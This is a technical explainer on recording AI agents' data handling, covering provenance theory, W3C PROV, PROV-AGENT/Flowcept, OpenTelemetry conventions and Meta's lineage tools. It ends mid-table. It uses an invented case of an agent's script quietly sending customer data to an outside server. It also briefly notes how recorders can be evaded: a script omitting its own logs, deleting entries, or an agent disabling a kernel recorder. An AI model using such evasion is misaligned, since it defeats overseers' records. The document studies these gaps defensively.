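# Data provenance and lineage tracking for AI agents: recording from inside the application and from the operating system

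## Provenance, lineage and where an agent's data handling can be recorded

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, what happened to it, and which people or programs were responsible. Data lineage is the path the data took from its sources, through each transformation, to wherever it ended up. The word provenance comes from the art world, where it meant the documents that set out a work's origin and past owners and help people judge its authenticity (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017, *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*). Computer scientists first applied the idea to databases, and now use it for tasks as different as repeating a scientific computation and reconstructing a break-in.

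An AI agent is a program that uses a control loop to connect a language model to tools. The tools are functions that act on a computer, for example by reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The loop sends the model the user's request and a description of the tools. If the model's reply names a tool, the loop runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains an answer and no tool request.

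An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, so someone reading the code can tell roughly which files it will open. An agent's steps depend on what the model outputs during the run, so finding out afterwards which files the agent read and where their contents went requires a record made at the time.

The orders run is an invented example. A user asks an agent to summarise orders.csv, a shop's list of recent orders. The agent runs a script that reads orders.csv, but the script also reads customers.csv, sends a summary to a server outside the company and writes report.md. The agent then tells the user that the summary is ready.

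The user never mentioned customers.csv or an outside server. There may be a harmless explanation (for example, the script looks up each customer's region and the server draws the charts), or customer data may have leaked. Two kinds of recording can provide the facts needed to tell which happened. With application-level instrumentation, code inside the agent's software, or in a library it uses, reports what the software does. With system-level capture, the operating system records the effects of programs from outside, without any change to them.

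### Two usages of the words

Researchers tend to use "provenance" and "lineage" to mean the same thing. In *Provenance in Databases*, Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) describe provenance as information about the origins and history of data, and add that it is also called lineage. Pasquier and colleagues, whose CamFlow system records data flows from inside the Linux operating system, treat the two words as synonyms too, along with "pedigree". In *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006) use "provenance or lineage" for the complete history or ancestry of an item.

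People who manage company data often distinguish lineage from provenance. According to *Data Lineage vs. Data Provenance*, from the data catalogue software maker DataHub, lineage is the answer to "how did this data get here, and what changed it?", while provenance covers who created the data, under what conditions and with what authority. *Data Provenance vs. Data Lineage*, from the cloud database company Snowflake, makes the same distinction and gives the example of a revenue figure. The figure's lineage is its path from a sales system to a staging table, then through a transformation to an executive's dashboard. Its provenance includes the fact that an authorised job, owned by the data engineering team, loaded it from the sales system.

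Both pages advertise products, so they are better evidence of how practitioners talk than of any agreed standard. The difference between provenance and lineage is also smaller than it sounds. DataHub acknowledges that its product has no separate provenance feature. It stores ownership records, timestamps and source identifiers in the same graph as the lineage, and an auditor works out the provenance from that graph.

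Still, the practitioners' distinction reflects a real difference in the orders run. We can ask about the data's path, such as whether anything from customers.csv reached the outside server, or about its origin and authority, such as whether the customers had agreed to that use and whether the file was the shop's official customer list or somebody's old export. A recorder that starts when the agent starts can't capture the events needed to answer the questions about origin and authority, because they happened earlier. At best, it can store an identifier that leads back to someone else's records.

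### What a result depends on

"This output came from these inputs" can mean several things, and database researchers have worked out the differences exactly. This was easier for them because a database query states the transformation in a small formal language, so fixed rules can derive from the query how each result depends on each record.

Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, defined the lineage of a result as the exact set of source records that produced it. In their example, an investor keeps a list of promising industries, which a query computes from tables of daily prices, purchases and earnings. The investor picks the entry "computer" and asks why it is there. Its lineage is four records, all about one company: its latest price, its earnings and two purchases of its stock. A second computer company in the same tables is not included because it did not meet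 the query's conditions.

Their definition puts two requirements on the set. Running the operation on only those records must give exactly the result in question. The operation must also still produce some output if the set's records from any one table are reduced to any single one of them, which rules out records that contribute nothing. The lineage is the largest set that meets both requirements, so it leaves out no contributor.

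A smaller example, adapted from Cheney and colleagues, shows what such a set leaves out. A travel site has a table of agencies and a table of tours. Record *p* gives the agency BayTours and its phone number. Records *r* and *s* describe two BayTours boat tours, one in Santa Cruz and one in Monterey. A query for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour returns BayTours. The query can derive that row from *p* and *r*, or from *p* and *s*.

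| Form | Value for the BayTours row | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {p, r, s} | Which records contributed at all? |
| Why-provenance | {{p, r}, {p, s}} | Which combinations of records are each enough? |
| How-provenance | p·r + p·s | In how many ways did the query build the row, and from what? |
| Where-provenance | the phone field of p, for the phone number | Which field did the value come from? |

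Suppose BayTours drops the Santa Cruz tour, which removes record *r*. The lineage {p, r, s} doesn't show whether BayTours stays in the result, because a row that needed all three records would have the same lineage. The why-provenance shows that the row stays, because the combination {p, s} is still intact. Removing *p* would remove the row, because both combinations include it.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced why-provenance. Cheney and colleagues explain it using witnesses, which are sets of input records that are enough to guarantee a result. Adding irrelevant records to a witness produces another witness, so the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database. Why-provenance therefore keeps only the witnesses that follow the structure of the query. For example, {p, r, s} is a witness for the BayTours row, but why-provenance excludes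 it because the query combines one agency record with one tour record at a time.

How-provenance adds the structure of the derivation. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, proposed the name in a footnote. They tag every input record with a symbol and let the query do algebra on the tags. Where the query combines records, it multiplies their tags. Where it has alternative ways to reach the same row, it adds them. The result is a polynomial. (A semiring, the structure in the title, is any set of values whose addition and multiplication obey the familiar laws, with no need for subtraction or division.)

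In an example from Green and colleagues, two output rows depend on the same pair of records, *r* and *s*, so flat sets cannot tell the rows apart. Their polynomials differ: 2r² + rs for the first row and 2s² + rs for the second. The first polynomial means that the query reached the row in three ways, two of which used *r* twice and one of which used *r* together with *s*. If *r* turns out to be unreliable, it can be set to zero. The first polynomial then becomes zero, so that row has no support left, while the second becomes 2s² and its row survives. Other substitutions answer other questions, such as how many times a row occurs. With five copies of *r* in the database and one of *s*, the first row occurs 2·25 + 5·1 = 55 times. Green and colleagues prove that evaluating the polynomial afterwards always gives the same answer as running the query on the substituted values from the start.

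Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" to mean the flat set of contributing records, which Cheney and colleagues call lineage, so readers of both papers can easily confuse the terms.

The finer forms of provenance also depend on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues compare two queries that return the same rows from any database, one of which makes a redundant second pass over the same table. For a row that the shorter query derives from the record *t* alone, the longer one gives the why-provenance {{t}, {t, t′}}. Two scripts that produce identical reports can likewise have different provenance. That seems right for a log, since a log records what happened in a run, not which runs would have had the same outcome.

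Where-provenance matters most for leaks. In the travel example, the tours *r* and *s* decide whether BayTours appears, but nothing is copied from either record into the result. The phone number comes from *p*. A privacy officer would treat two possible uses of customers.csv in the orders run very differently. If the script used the file only to drop orders from closed accounts, the customer records would influence the summary and why-provenance would list them, but nobody reading the summary on the outside server would see a customer's name. If the script copied email addresses into the summary, where-provenance would point to the email column.

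None of this carries over directly to an arbitrary script, because a script is not a query in a small algebra. Someone watching from outside sees only that the script read, say, two files and wrote a third. From that, they can recover at most something like lineage at the level of whole files, which may include files that contributed nothing to the output.

### The W3C PROV model

Outside databases, the usual vocabulary for provenance is *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent.

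Relations named in the past tense connect entities, activities and agents. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and an activity *was associated with* an agent. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a newspaper chart of crime figures that a blogger suspects contains an error. The blogger can follow the record back from the chart to the step that drew it, then to a table of figures by region, and then to the step that compiled the table from a government dataset and a list of regions. Both steps were associated with Derek, who acted on behalf of a chart company. The blogger can therefore check each step separately and knows whom to ask.

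In the same vocabulary, the orders run looks like this:

- The script's execution *used* orders.csv.
- The script's execution *used* customers.csv.
- report.md *was generated by* the script's execution.
- The message to the outside server *was generated by* the script's execution.
- The script's execution *was associated with* the AI agent.
- The AI agent *acted on behalf of* the user.

The model has a separate relation, *was derived from*, for stating that the message derives from customers.csv. W3C is explicit that use followed by generation does not establish this relation. In its example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. The standard leaves open how to establish derivation. This problem recurs throughout provenance tracking because derivation, unlike use and generation, is hard to record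 from outside a program.

If someone edits customers.csv the day after the run, the record should still refer to the file as it was during the run. An entity in PROV has "fixed aspects", so PROV treats the two states of the file as different entities, much as a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may be different entities in a record of its journey.

In PROV, the word "agent" covers people, organisations and running software, so the AI agent, the user and the shop could all be agents in the record of one run. An agent that delegates to another keeps some of the responsibility. Pasquier and colleagues, working at the level of the operating system, instead treat processes as activities and reserve "agent" for the users and groups on whose behalf the processes run. In such a record the AI agent would be an activity, and the PROV agent would be the account it ran under.

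In PROV, an association can also refer to a plan, which is an entity that represents the steps an agent meant to take. The request to summarise orders.csv could be recorded as a plan, or part of one. A reviewer could then compare it with what the script did and notice that the request included no second file or server.

### Processes, system calls and spans

An agent's control loop runs as a process, which is a running program with its own memory. When the loop runs the script, the operating system starts another process for it. Neither process can access the disk or the network directly. Both must use system calls, which are requests for particular services from the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The script in the orders run makes a series of system calls to open and read orders.csv and customers.csv, connect to the server's address, send data, and create and write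 to report.md.

This makes the kernel an attractive place for a recorder. The script's files and connections pass through the kernel whatever language it is written in, even if its author did nothing to support provenance tracking. A recorder there can capture file names, addresses and bytes, but not the reason for a request or what the script does with the data in its own memory between system calls.

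On Linux, eBPF is a common way to record such events. It runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file. Before accepting a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will not access memory it has no right to. The program can then copy the details of each event to a buffer, from which an ordinary process collects them. This works without altering the monitored software or building a new kernel.

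The terms used for instrumentation inside applications come from engineers who needed to follow one request through many services. A span records one operation's name, start time, end time and attributes. A trace is the set of linked spans that belong to one request or task. The trace for the orders run might contain a span for the user's request and, beneath it, one span for each call to the model and one for the tool call that ran the script.

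The spans link up only if each component has the identifier of the trace it belongs to. Passing that identifier from one component to the next, often in a web request header, is called context propagation. In the orders run, the trace stops at the tool call unless the script's author wrote code to pick up the identifier and emit spans. It then records that the agent ran a script for, say, four seconds and that it finished without an error, but nothing about customers.csv.

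### Disclosed and observed records

Provenance researchers call a record "disclosed" if the monitored program makes it about itself, and "observed" if something outside the program makes it by watching the program. Both terms go back at least to *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection* (Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006). The paper's wording ("We call this form of provenance collection observed") suggests that Braun and colleagues were coining "observed", though it does not rule out earlier use.

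Braun and colleagues at Harvard built PASS, a storage system that watched every process on a Linux machine and attached a history to each file a process wrote. Most other provenance systems of the time relied on disclosure, in which scientists typed in notes or described their analysis as a workflow for an engine to run. Disclosed records are rich in meaning because the person writing them knows, for instance, that a step normalised gene data, but people have to stay within tools that support disclosure. Observation, the approach PASS took, covers every program by default and requires no effort from the user, but it captures less meaning. An observing system often cannot determine which inputs affected an output, so it has to record every input that might have, and some of the recorded connections are false.

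Their best example combines GenePattern, an environment for computational biology, with PASS. GenePattern keeps a disclosed record of which analysis turned which input into which result. If a researcher "fixes" an input file by hand outside GenePattern, the same analysis on what looks like the same file gives a different answer, and GenePattern's record does not explain why. PASS would have recorded the edit, as well as any change in the version of the mathematics library, which GenePattern could not always detect. PASS had no representation of an "analysis", but GenePattern could supply one.

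A recorder that relies on observation must also decide when a changed file counts as a new version. Braun and colleagues describe two processes, one that reads file *a* and later writes file *b*, and another that reads *b* and later writes *a*. If the recorder keeps a single node for each file, *a* descends from *b* and *b* from *a*, which makes each file its own ancestor. Creating a new version at every write avoids this cycle but produces far too many meaningless versions. The PASS team tried grouping writes into versions and merging processes caught in a cycle, but still called the problem open. Agents often run into a simple form of it, because an agent may read a draft, revise it and save it under the same name dozens of times in a task. A disclosed record avoids the problem because the developer who wrote the reporting code knows what counts as one revision.

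The boundary between observed and disclosed provenance is blurry, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge. A workflow engine observes the steps it runs, but it depends on a description that a person disclosed. An agent's control loop also combines the two. Its log is a disclosed record of what the loop sent to the model, what came back and which tool it started. But the loop can observe the script only from outside, and normally gets just the command line and whatever the script prints.

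The 2006 comparison is mostly about effort and completeness, but for agents, whether the record can be trusted matters at least as much. A script that deliberately sends customer data abroad will not emit a span about it, and a program that can write to its own log can often delete entries too. An observer in the kernel does not rely on the script to report its own actions. This makes it closer to a reference monitor, the security term for a mechanism that observes every relevant access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. How close it comes depends on the system and on whether the agent has enough privilege on the machine to switch the recorder off.

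### What a complete record of the orders run would contain

A complete record would let someone find out, weeks later, what the agent did with the shop's data and at whose request. The table lists the main parts and how much of each the different kinds of recorder can capture, assuming that the script itself reports nothing.

| Part of the record | The agent's own code | The operating system |
|---|---|---|
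| The user's request | Full text | No direct trace of its meaning |
| Each model call | Full input and output | Usually an encrypted connection |
| The start of the script | The tool call and command | A new process, its parent and its command |
| The reading of both files | Missing | File names, times and processes |
| The message to the server | Missing | Address and size, and contents if unencrypted |
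| The writing of report.md | Missing, unless the agent opens the file | File name, time and process |
| Which customer records shaped the message | Missing | Missing |

The columns complement each other, but combining them into one record requires attribution, which means establishing which tool call each process belongs to. For example, the agent's log might show that a tool call ran a script, while the kernel's log shows that process 4,312 opened customers.csv. Linking the two is fairly easy when one agent runs one script, because the times match and the kernel records which process started which. It is harder when an agent runs several tools at once, or when a script leaves something running in the background after the tool call has returned.

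The record would also need the version of the script that ran. If the model had just written the script, the text of the model call contains it, and a reviewer can look for the instruction that led to the second file. If the script was already in the folder, its history would have to be traced through whoever put it there, and the agent may have run it without the model ever receiving its contents as input. The system calls would look much the same in both cases, even though responsibility would be quite different.

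The shop's owner may also want to confirm that the agent never opened payroll.csv. A log with no such event supports that conclusion only if the recorder could not have missed one. This requires a much more complete log than showing that the agent read customers.csv, for which a single reliable entry is enough.

The bottom row of the table is the hardest to fill. To identify which customer records shaped the message, a recorder would have to follow data through the script's memory, or the script would have to track its own dependencies, as a database query can. Without either, it is safest to assume that everything the script sent or wrote after reading customers.csv may depend on that file.

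Model calls create the same uncertainty. The control loop can save the full input and output of each call, but the saved text does not show which parts of the input affected the output. Once the input contains both the user's request and the script's printed output, anything the model produces afterwards may derive from either. Anyone reading the log has to assume that it derives from both, unless the system labels data and carries the labels through model calls, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

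## PROV-AGENT: recording an agent from inside its own code

W3C PROV has a type for agents but none for prompts, model calls or responses. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for these and describes software that records them while an agent runs. The paper deals with scientific workflows, in which computing tasks pass results to one another. An agent that steers such a workflow can misjudge a result, and later tasks then build on the mistake. Some agent frameworks already recorded prompts and responses, but usually apart from the record of the other tasks, which made it hard to follow an error between the two records.

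### Prompts, responses and decisions in PROV

PROV-AGENT keeps PROV's three basic types and defines subtypes of them. The examples in the table come from a 3D-printing workflow that Souza and colleagues use throughout their paper.

| PROV-AGENT type | Kind of PROV type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | The agent that chooses how to print the next layer |
| AgentTool | Activity | One run of the function that makes the choice |
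| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to the language model |
| Prompt, ResponseData | Entity | The text sent to the model and the text it returned |
| DomainData | Entity | Sensor readings, scores, and the choice itself |

PROV-AGENT records that a model call *used* a prompt and a model, whose entry includes its name, provider and settings. The call generates a response, which PROV-AGENT attributes to the agent. PROV-AGENT also records that the tool run *was informed by* the model call. In PROV, this means that the run used something the call produced, but the relation doesn't specify what.

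PROV-AGENT represents a decision as domain data attributed to an agent, not as a separate type, so the next task can use it just as it would use a sensor reading. This lets someone trace a badly printed layer back through a single graph to the agent's decision, the prompt behind it and the sensor data behind that prompt.

### From a function call to a database entry

Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. Their agent's tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP tool is a function with named arguments and a return value, so the function call is a convenient place to record data.

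The developer adds a decorator to each tool. In Python, a decorator is a line above a function's definition that wraps the function in other code. Flowcept's code records the arguments, runs the function and records what it returns. In an example from *Provenance Capture Methods*, part of Flowcept's manual, a function doubles its argument *x*. Calling it with 21 produces a record with x = 21 under "used" and y = 42 under "generated". If the function fails, the record contains an error status and the error message. The decorator for agent tools also links the record to the agent, which Flowcept registers under an identifier and a name when the MCP server starts.

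To record model calls, the developer must replace the model client with a wrapper, an object that the code calls in the same way. The wrapper forwards the prompt to the model, returns the response, and records both along with the model's details.

Each record then goes to a message queue, which holds it until a consumer process collects it. The consumer converts the record to a common format and writes it to a database. Programs on several machines can send records to the same database, but the developer has to give each program the same workflow identifier. In the manual's example, the developer propagates this context by hand, passing the identifier on the command line.

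According to Flowcept's *Data Schemas*, the database holds only two types of record, workflows and tasks. It stores prompts and responses inside these records and uses identifiers to preserve the relations between them.

By default, Flowcept lists every argument a function received as "used", including any the function ignored. It does not list files the function opened by itself. The resulting record resembles lineage as database researchers define it, but at the level of function arguments, and it can include too much or too little.

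### The 3D-printing evaluation

The evaluation uses a workflow under development at Oak Ridge that spans several facilities. Sensors on a metal 3D printer in one building collect data on each layer. A supercomputer in another runs a physics model that predicts the consequences of possible choices for upcoming layers, and a separate task scores each choice. The agent's tool sends the scores, earlier decisions and the user's guidance to GPT-4o, a model hosted in the cloud. The resulting decision becomes an input to the next layer's decision. A print can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake can affect many later decisions.

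The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not ready, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one. They show how the graph answers five questions:

1. What is the complete lineage of a decision, back to the first input?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, which scores did it have, and what was its reasoning?
3. Which prompt and response were behind a surprising decision?
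4. How did a decision influence later activities?
5. Where did erroneous data originate, and how did it spread?

For the third question, the query starts from the decision about layer 2, finds the tool run that produced it, and follows the link to the model call and its prompt and response. The user must first notice that the decision is wrong, because nothing in the graph marks it as a hallucination. Flowcept also has a chat agent that lets users ask such questions in plain language.

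Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and they did not measure how much the recording slows the workflow or what share of events it misses. The evaluation shows that the provenance model can express the five questions and that the software can store the data needed to answer them. Because each decision is an input to the next, the fourth query, run from layer 2, returns every later decision, including any that the mistake there did not affect. The second query returns the language model's response as its reasoning, but the reasons a model writes down may not be what determined its output.

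A recorder in the operating system could not capture the data needed to answer the second or third question, because the connection to the model provider is normally encrypted. The first question would also be hard to answer if one long-running process handles every layer, because the system calls would show data entering and leaving that process but not which reading belonged to which decision. The tool's code has that information because the layer number is one of its variables.

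In the printing workflow, the tool calls the model, so the code of one function has access to both the tool run and the model call that the link connects. Usually, though, an agent's model names a tool in its reply, and the control loop then runs that tool. *Was informed by* can express this order too, but the paper does not explain how Flowcept would match the reply to the tool run. The loop's developer would probably have to pass an identifier from the reply to the tool run.

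### What the developer has to do

Every tool needs a decorator, and every model client needs a wrapper. If a developer adds a tool and forgets the decorator, the tool works normally but leaves no record of its own. The manual also requires the MCP decorator to be placed above Flowcept's. If instrumentation is switched off in the settings file, decorated functions run as usual but Flowcept doesn't record them. An empty record can therefore mean that the agent did nothing, someone forgot a line of code, or a setting was wrong.

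For some outside tools, an adapter can replace the decorators. According to Flowcept's repository page, adapters collect provenance without changes to users' code, but users must write one for any tool that does not have one yet. Someone then has to update the adapter when the tool changes.

The text of the 2025 paper calls Flowcept's decorator for agent tools `flowcept_agent_tool`, but the manual calls it `agent_flowcept_task`. The name in the paper may no longer work.

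### The orders run with PROV-AGENT

Suppose the shop's agent has a general tool for running commands, and its developer has decorated that tool, wrapped the model client and linked the two. The orders run would produce roughly these records:

- The first model call *used* a prompt with the user's request and *generated* a response asking to run the script on orders.csv.
- The tool execution *was informed by* the first model call. It *used* the command and *generated* the script's printed output.
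- The second model call *used* a prompt containing that output and *generated* the message that the summary was ready.

This is a good account of why the script ran. It does not show that the script read customers.csv, connected to the outside server or wrote report.md, because Flowcept's code was not part of the script's process. Even orders.csv appears only as a name in the command, without its version.

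The script could report these events itself if its author imported Flowcept, decorated the functions that read files and send data, and had the script accept the workflow identifier. That is realistic for a script the shop maintains. But if the model wrote the script during the run, the model would also have to write the reporting code, and a malicious script would not include it.

The developer could instead replace the general command tool with two decorated functions, one for reading a file and one for contacting a server. Each read and each connection would then produce a record. But the agent could no longer write and run its own scripts, which is often the reason for using an agent.

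### Tracing products and OpenTelemetry

Software companies sell tools that record similar events as spans and traces, mainly so that developers can find slow, expensive or failing steps. Many of these tools build on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats and libraries for such data. OpenTelemetry also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and their fields, so that different programs can use the same name for the same thing. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), the project formed a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group first covered model calls and later added agents, tools and MCP.

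In a trace of the orders run, the nested spans show which operation ran inside which, but not what data passed between them. The conventions provide a tool call identifier for that. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of fields as of June 2026, a model's request for the weather in Paris and the tool's result carry the same identifier. If the trace includes the messages, a reader can match each model response to the tool call it led to, even when several tools ran at once.

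By default, though, the trace omits prompts, responses and tool arguments. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that recording them is opt-in. They can contain personal data, they may exceed a product's size limits, and more people may have access to a company's traces than to its database. With the default settings, the trace of the orders run would show that the agent ran a command for four seconds but not which command. Flowcept, by contrast, records every argument unless the developer writes code to drop some.

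Tracing systems may also keep only a sample of traces. According to Holloran, the conventions specify certain fields to be set at the start of a span so the sampler can use them to decide whether to keep the trace. A sample is enough to find out why requests are slow, but not to establish that an agent never opened payroll.csv.

Without context propagation, an agent and an MCP server produce two unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions, which appeared in version 1.39, join them if both sides pass on the trace's identifier.

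The products differ in how closely they follow the conventions. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026) compared and ranked about 15 of them in May 2026. Groves is an engineer at Datadog, which sells a product that receives such traces. Groves calls the ranking personal, but the individual findings are specific enough to check.

| Product | What Groves found |
|---|---|
| Langfuse, OpenInference | Replace the agreed names with their own |
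| Spring AI | Uses the right names but sends every value as text, including numbers |
| OpenLIT | Attaches tool calls to the parent span and gives them no spans of their own |
| OpenLLMetry | Renamed its fields to match in early 2026, and also sends the old names |
| Pydantic AI, AWS Strands, Microsoft Agent Framework | Follow the recent conventions closely |

OpenLIT's choice matters most for provenance, because a tool call without a span is harder to link to its inputs, results and later effects. Groves also warns that if the receiving product does not recognise a name, the dashboard shows zeros and no error message.

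More frameworks now emit OpenTelemetry data themselves, so developers don't need to add a separate wrapper. Developers who keep an old wrapper may get two spans for one operation, which a reader could mistake for two model calls. Model providers have begun to offer traces too. In October 2026, Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its Claude Platform as a public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

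### How often the names have changed

In early December 2026 the generative-AI conventions still had the status "Development", which means names can change. Holloran advises developers to pin the version of the instrumentation they use and not to build a dashboard they can't rename. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August.

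Greptime's version history shows changes to these conventions in all five releases from 1.37 to 1.41. Many added fields, such as those for evaluation scores, that programs could ignore if they didn't need them. Renamed and removed fields make more work. OpenTelemetry's June 2026 list has 50 current generative-AI fields and ten deprecated ones. Eight of the deprecated fields have replacements. For example, `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`, and the field for prompt tokens became one for input tokens. The other two, `gen_ai.prompt` and `gen_ai.completion`, have no direct replacement. The company Sentry keeps its own list, *Gen_ai Attributes*, in which 12 of 51 fields are deprecated.

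The two fields without a replacement held the text of prompts and responses, which an investigator would most want to read. OpenTelemetry first told developers to report this text as events. Version 1.37 then replaced the events for individual messages with three fields for system instructions, input messages and output messages. A program that followed the conventions throughout would have had to change where it stored conversations at least twice.

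Another renaming may have happened since June. The June list has `cache_creation` for tokens written to a provider's cache, but Holloran's December article has `cache_write`.

Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing instrumentation should keep sending the names from version 1.36 or earlier by default, and send the newest ones only if the user opts in. This keeps existing systems such as dashboards working, but it leaves two sets of names in use. The problem is worse for provenance than for monitoring speed or cost, because people may consult provenance records years later. Anyone searching a year of agent runs has to look for both the old and the new names, or convert the stored records.

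The website software Drupal has a module that reports on AI calls. In *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, its developers planned to send the conventions' names alongside the module's own and to translate providers and operations into the conventions' terms. They left renaming spans and removing old fields to version 2.0, since those changes would break users' dashboards. They also postponed recording prompts and responses, partly because the conventions for them were unsettled.

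Fields with the same name can hold values that were counted differently. The conventions include cached tokens in the input token count, and so does OpenAI, but Anthropic leaves them out, as Holloran points out. If a developer copies both providers' counts directly into the same field, a heavily cached Anthropic call will appear to have used very few input tokens.

None of these examples includes the number of hours the work took, but OpenTelemetry's developers consider it substantial. The project's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work for each new framework: finding places to attach the recording code, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the output and keeping up with later changes. In November 2026 the project was testing whether a team of AI agents could do much of this work. The agents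 propose a plan, write the code and check the resulting data with a tool, and engineers review the plan and the code.

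## Meta's data lineage: instrumenting billions of lines of code

Unlike OpenTelemetry's developers, who have to fit their recording code to other people's frameworks, Meta can put recording code directly into the libraries its own programs share. It has done this across a codebase of billions of lines to track data between millions of assets, including database tables, logs and AI models.

Meta tracks data lineage to enforce purpose limitation, which means using data only for the purposes the company has stated. For example, people can enter their religious views on Facebook's dating service so that it can suggest matches who share them. Meta has promised not to use those answers to personalise its other products. To keep that promise, its engineers have to know where the answers go. The tools they built for this are part of what Meta calls its Privacy Aware Infrastructure.

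### The catalogue that had to come first

A lineage graph connects assets, so the assets must be named first. In its post on lineage, Meta describes several years of preliminary work in which engineers inventoried the assets, wrote a schema for each one (a description of its fields) and labeled each field to show what it contains.

In a later post, Meta (2025) says it began this groundwork a decade earlier and credits thousands of engineers with the work. The company's common format now describes over 100 million schemas in more than 100 data systems. Each asset also has a unique identifier, so recorders in different systems can refer to the same table.

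Annotation caused the most trouble. Meta first ran classifiers over stored data to guess what each field contained, but the digits of a 64-bit integer don't show whether it is a time or a user's identifier. The guesses also arrived late, after developers had moved on to other work. There was too much data to label entirely by hand, so Meta moved annotation to when a developer creates an asset. The developer declares in code that a field holds, for example, religious belief, and a classifier checks the declaration against sample data. Classifiers also propose labels, which the system can apply automatically if its confidence is high enough.

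A field's name is no more reliable than its digits for identifying personal data. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called `age`, which is personal data when it describes a person and harmless when it sets how long a cache keeps an entry. Meta now gathers context about each asset and uses a language model to reason about it, because manual review can't keep pace with new products. Meta draws its privacy tools as a pyramid with classification at the base, and warns that classification errors affect everything above.

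Lineage can spread those errors further. When the lineage record shows that one field is an exact copy of another, Meta gives the copy the same label. This saves a great deal of work, but if the first label is wrong, the label on every copy is wrong too.

### From diagrams to shared libraries

Traditionally, people collect lineage by reading the code and drawing the flows in diagrams or listing them in spreadsheets. According to Meta, this doesn't scale to billions of lines of code that engineers keep changing. A diagram can be out of date as soon as someone adds a line that writes to a new log.

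Meta then built a central lineage service and asked the owners of every system to report their data flows to it. Progress was slow because each team had to write its own collection code. Meta made more progress by writing libraries that included this code for the main languages its engineers use, such as Hack (Meta's own language for web code), C++ and Python.

If 500 products write their logs through one framework, engineers can add a recorder to that framework and capture what all 500 log, with no work from the products' developers. With Flowcept, a developer has to decorate each function, and a forgotten decorator leaves a gap in the record. However, the framework's recorder misses anything that code writes to a file or network connection without going through the framework.

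### Static analysis and logged queries

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. Meta's tools simulate the code's execution to find where a value could go, for instance from a web request that contains someone's religion, through a chain of function calls, to a log. They can find a flow in a branch that runs only once a year. They also report flows that never happen, because they have no data from real runs and may not detect that a branch never runs. If the script in the orders run had a debugging option that sent customers.csv to the outside server, and nobody ever switched it on, a static tool might still report the leak. For this reason, Meta's tools attach a confidence signal to each flow.

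Static analysis would be of little use on an agent's control loop, because the loop's code allows any tool's result to enter the model's input and the model's output to become any other tool's arguments. The analysis would correctly conclude that data can flow between any of the tools, but it wouldn't show which flows occurred in a particular run. It would be more useful on the script that the agent ran, since the script exists as text before it runs.

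Meta's data warehouse, where it stores data for later analysis, is easier to cover. Most processing there consists of SQL queries, which specify their inputs and outputs. Two of Meta's query engines, Presto and Spark, log the queries, and an analyser parses the log. In Meta's example, a query fills the table `safety_training_tbl` from `safety_log_tbl`. The analyser records a link between the two tables and finer links between columns, such as from `religion` to `target_religion`. The log contains only submitted queries, so dead code isn't a problem.

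Some jobs read data with a query but write the result by other means, so the log records only the read. Meta matches the read to the write using a job identifier, a trace identifier or details of the execution environment, much as context propagation links spans.

To track the data used in AI training, Meta parses the configurations of training jobs. One configuration names a table of dating data, a feature (a value computed for the model) that scores users' religion, and the ranking model that the job trains. From this, Meta can record that the model depends on the table and the feature. The record doesn't show which rows affected the model, or whether the model could reproduce any of them.

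### How Privacy Probes match values

Web code has no query to parse, so Meta supplements static analysis there by comparing the data itself while requests run. Its Privacy Probes are recording code inside the shared frameworks. They sit at sources, where data enters, and at sinks, where it leaves for a log, a database or another service. They work as follows:

1. For a sample of the traffic, the probes keep a copy in memory of the payloads (the data itself) at sources and sinks. They add the time, the asset's identifier and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress.
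2. They compare the source payloads with the sink payloads from the same request.
3. They sort the pairs. The match-set receives a pair if the two payloads are identical or one contains the other. The full-set receives every pair from the request, whether it matches or not.

If *S* is the set of source payloads in a request and *K* is the set of sink payloads, the full-set is *S* × *K*. The match-set contains only the pairs (*s*, *k*) in which the two payloads are equal or one contains the other. A request with five sources and eight sinks therefore adds 40 pairs to the full-set, even if data moved from only one source to one sink.

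Meta illustrates the comparison with religions that arrive at a web endpoint and reach three different logs.

| Data at the source | Data at the sink | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | "Atheist" | Exact match | High |
| "Buddhist" | A longer record that includes "Buddhist" | Contains | High |
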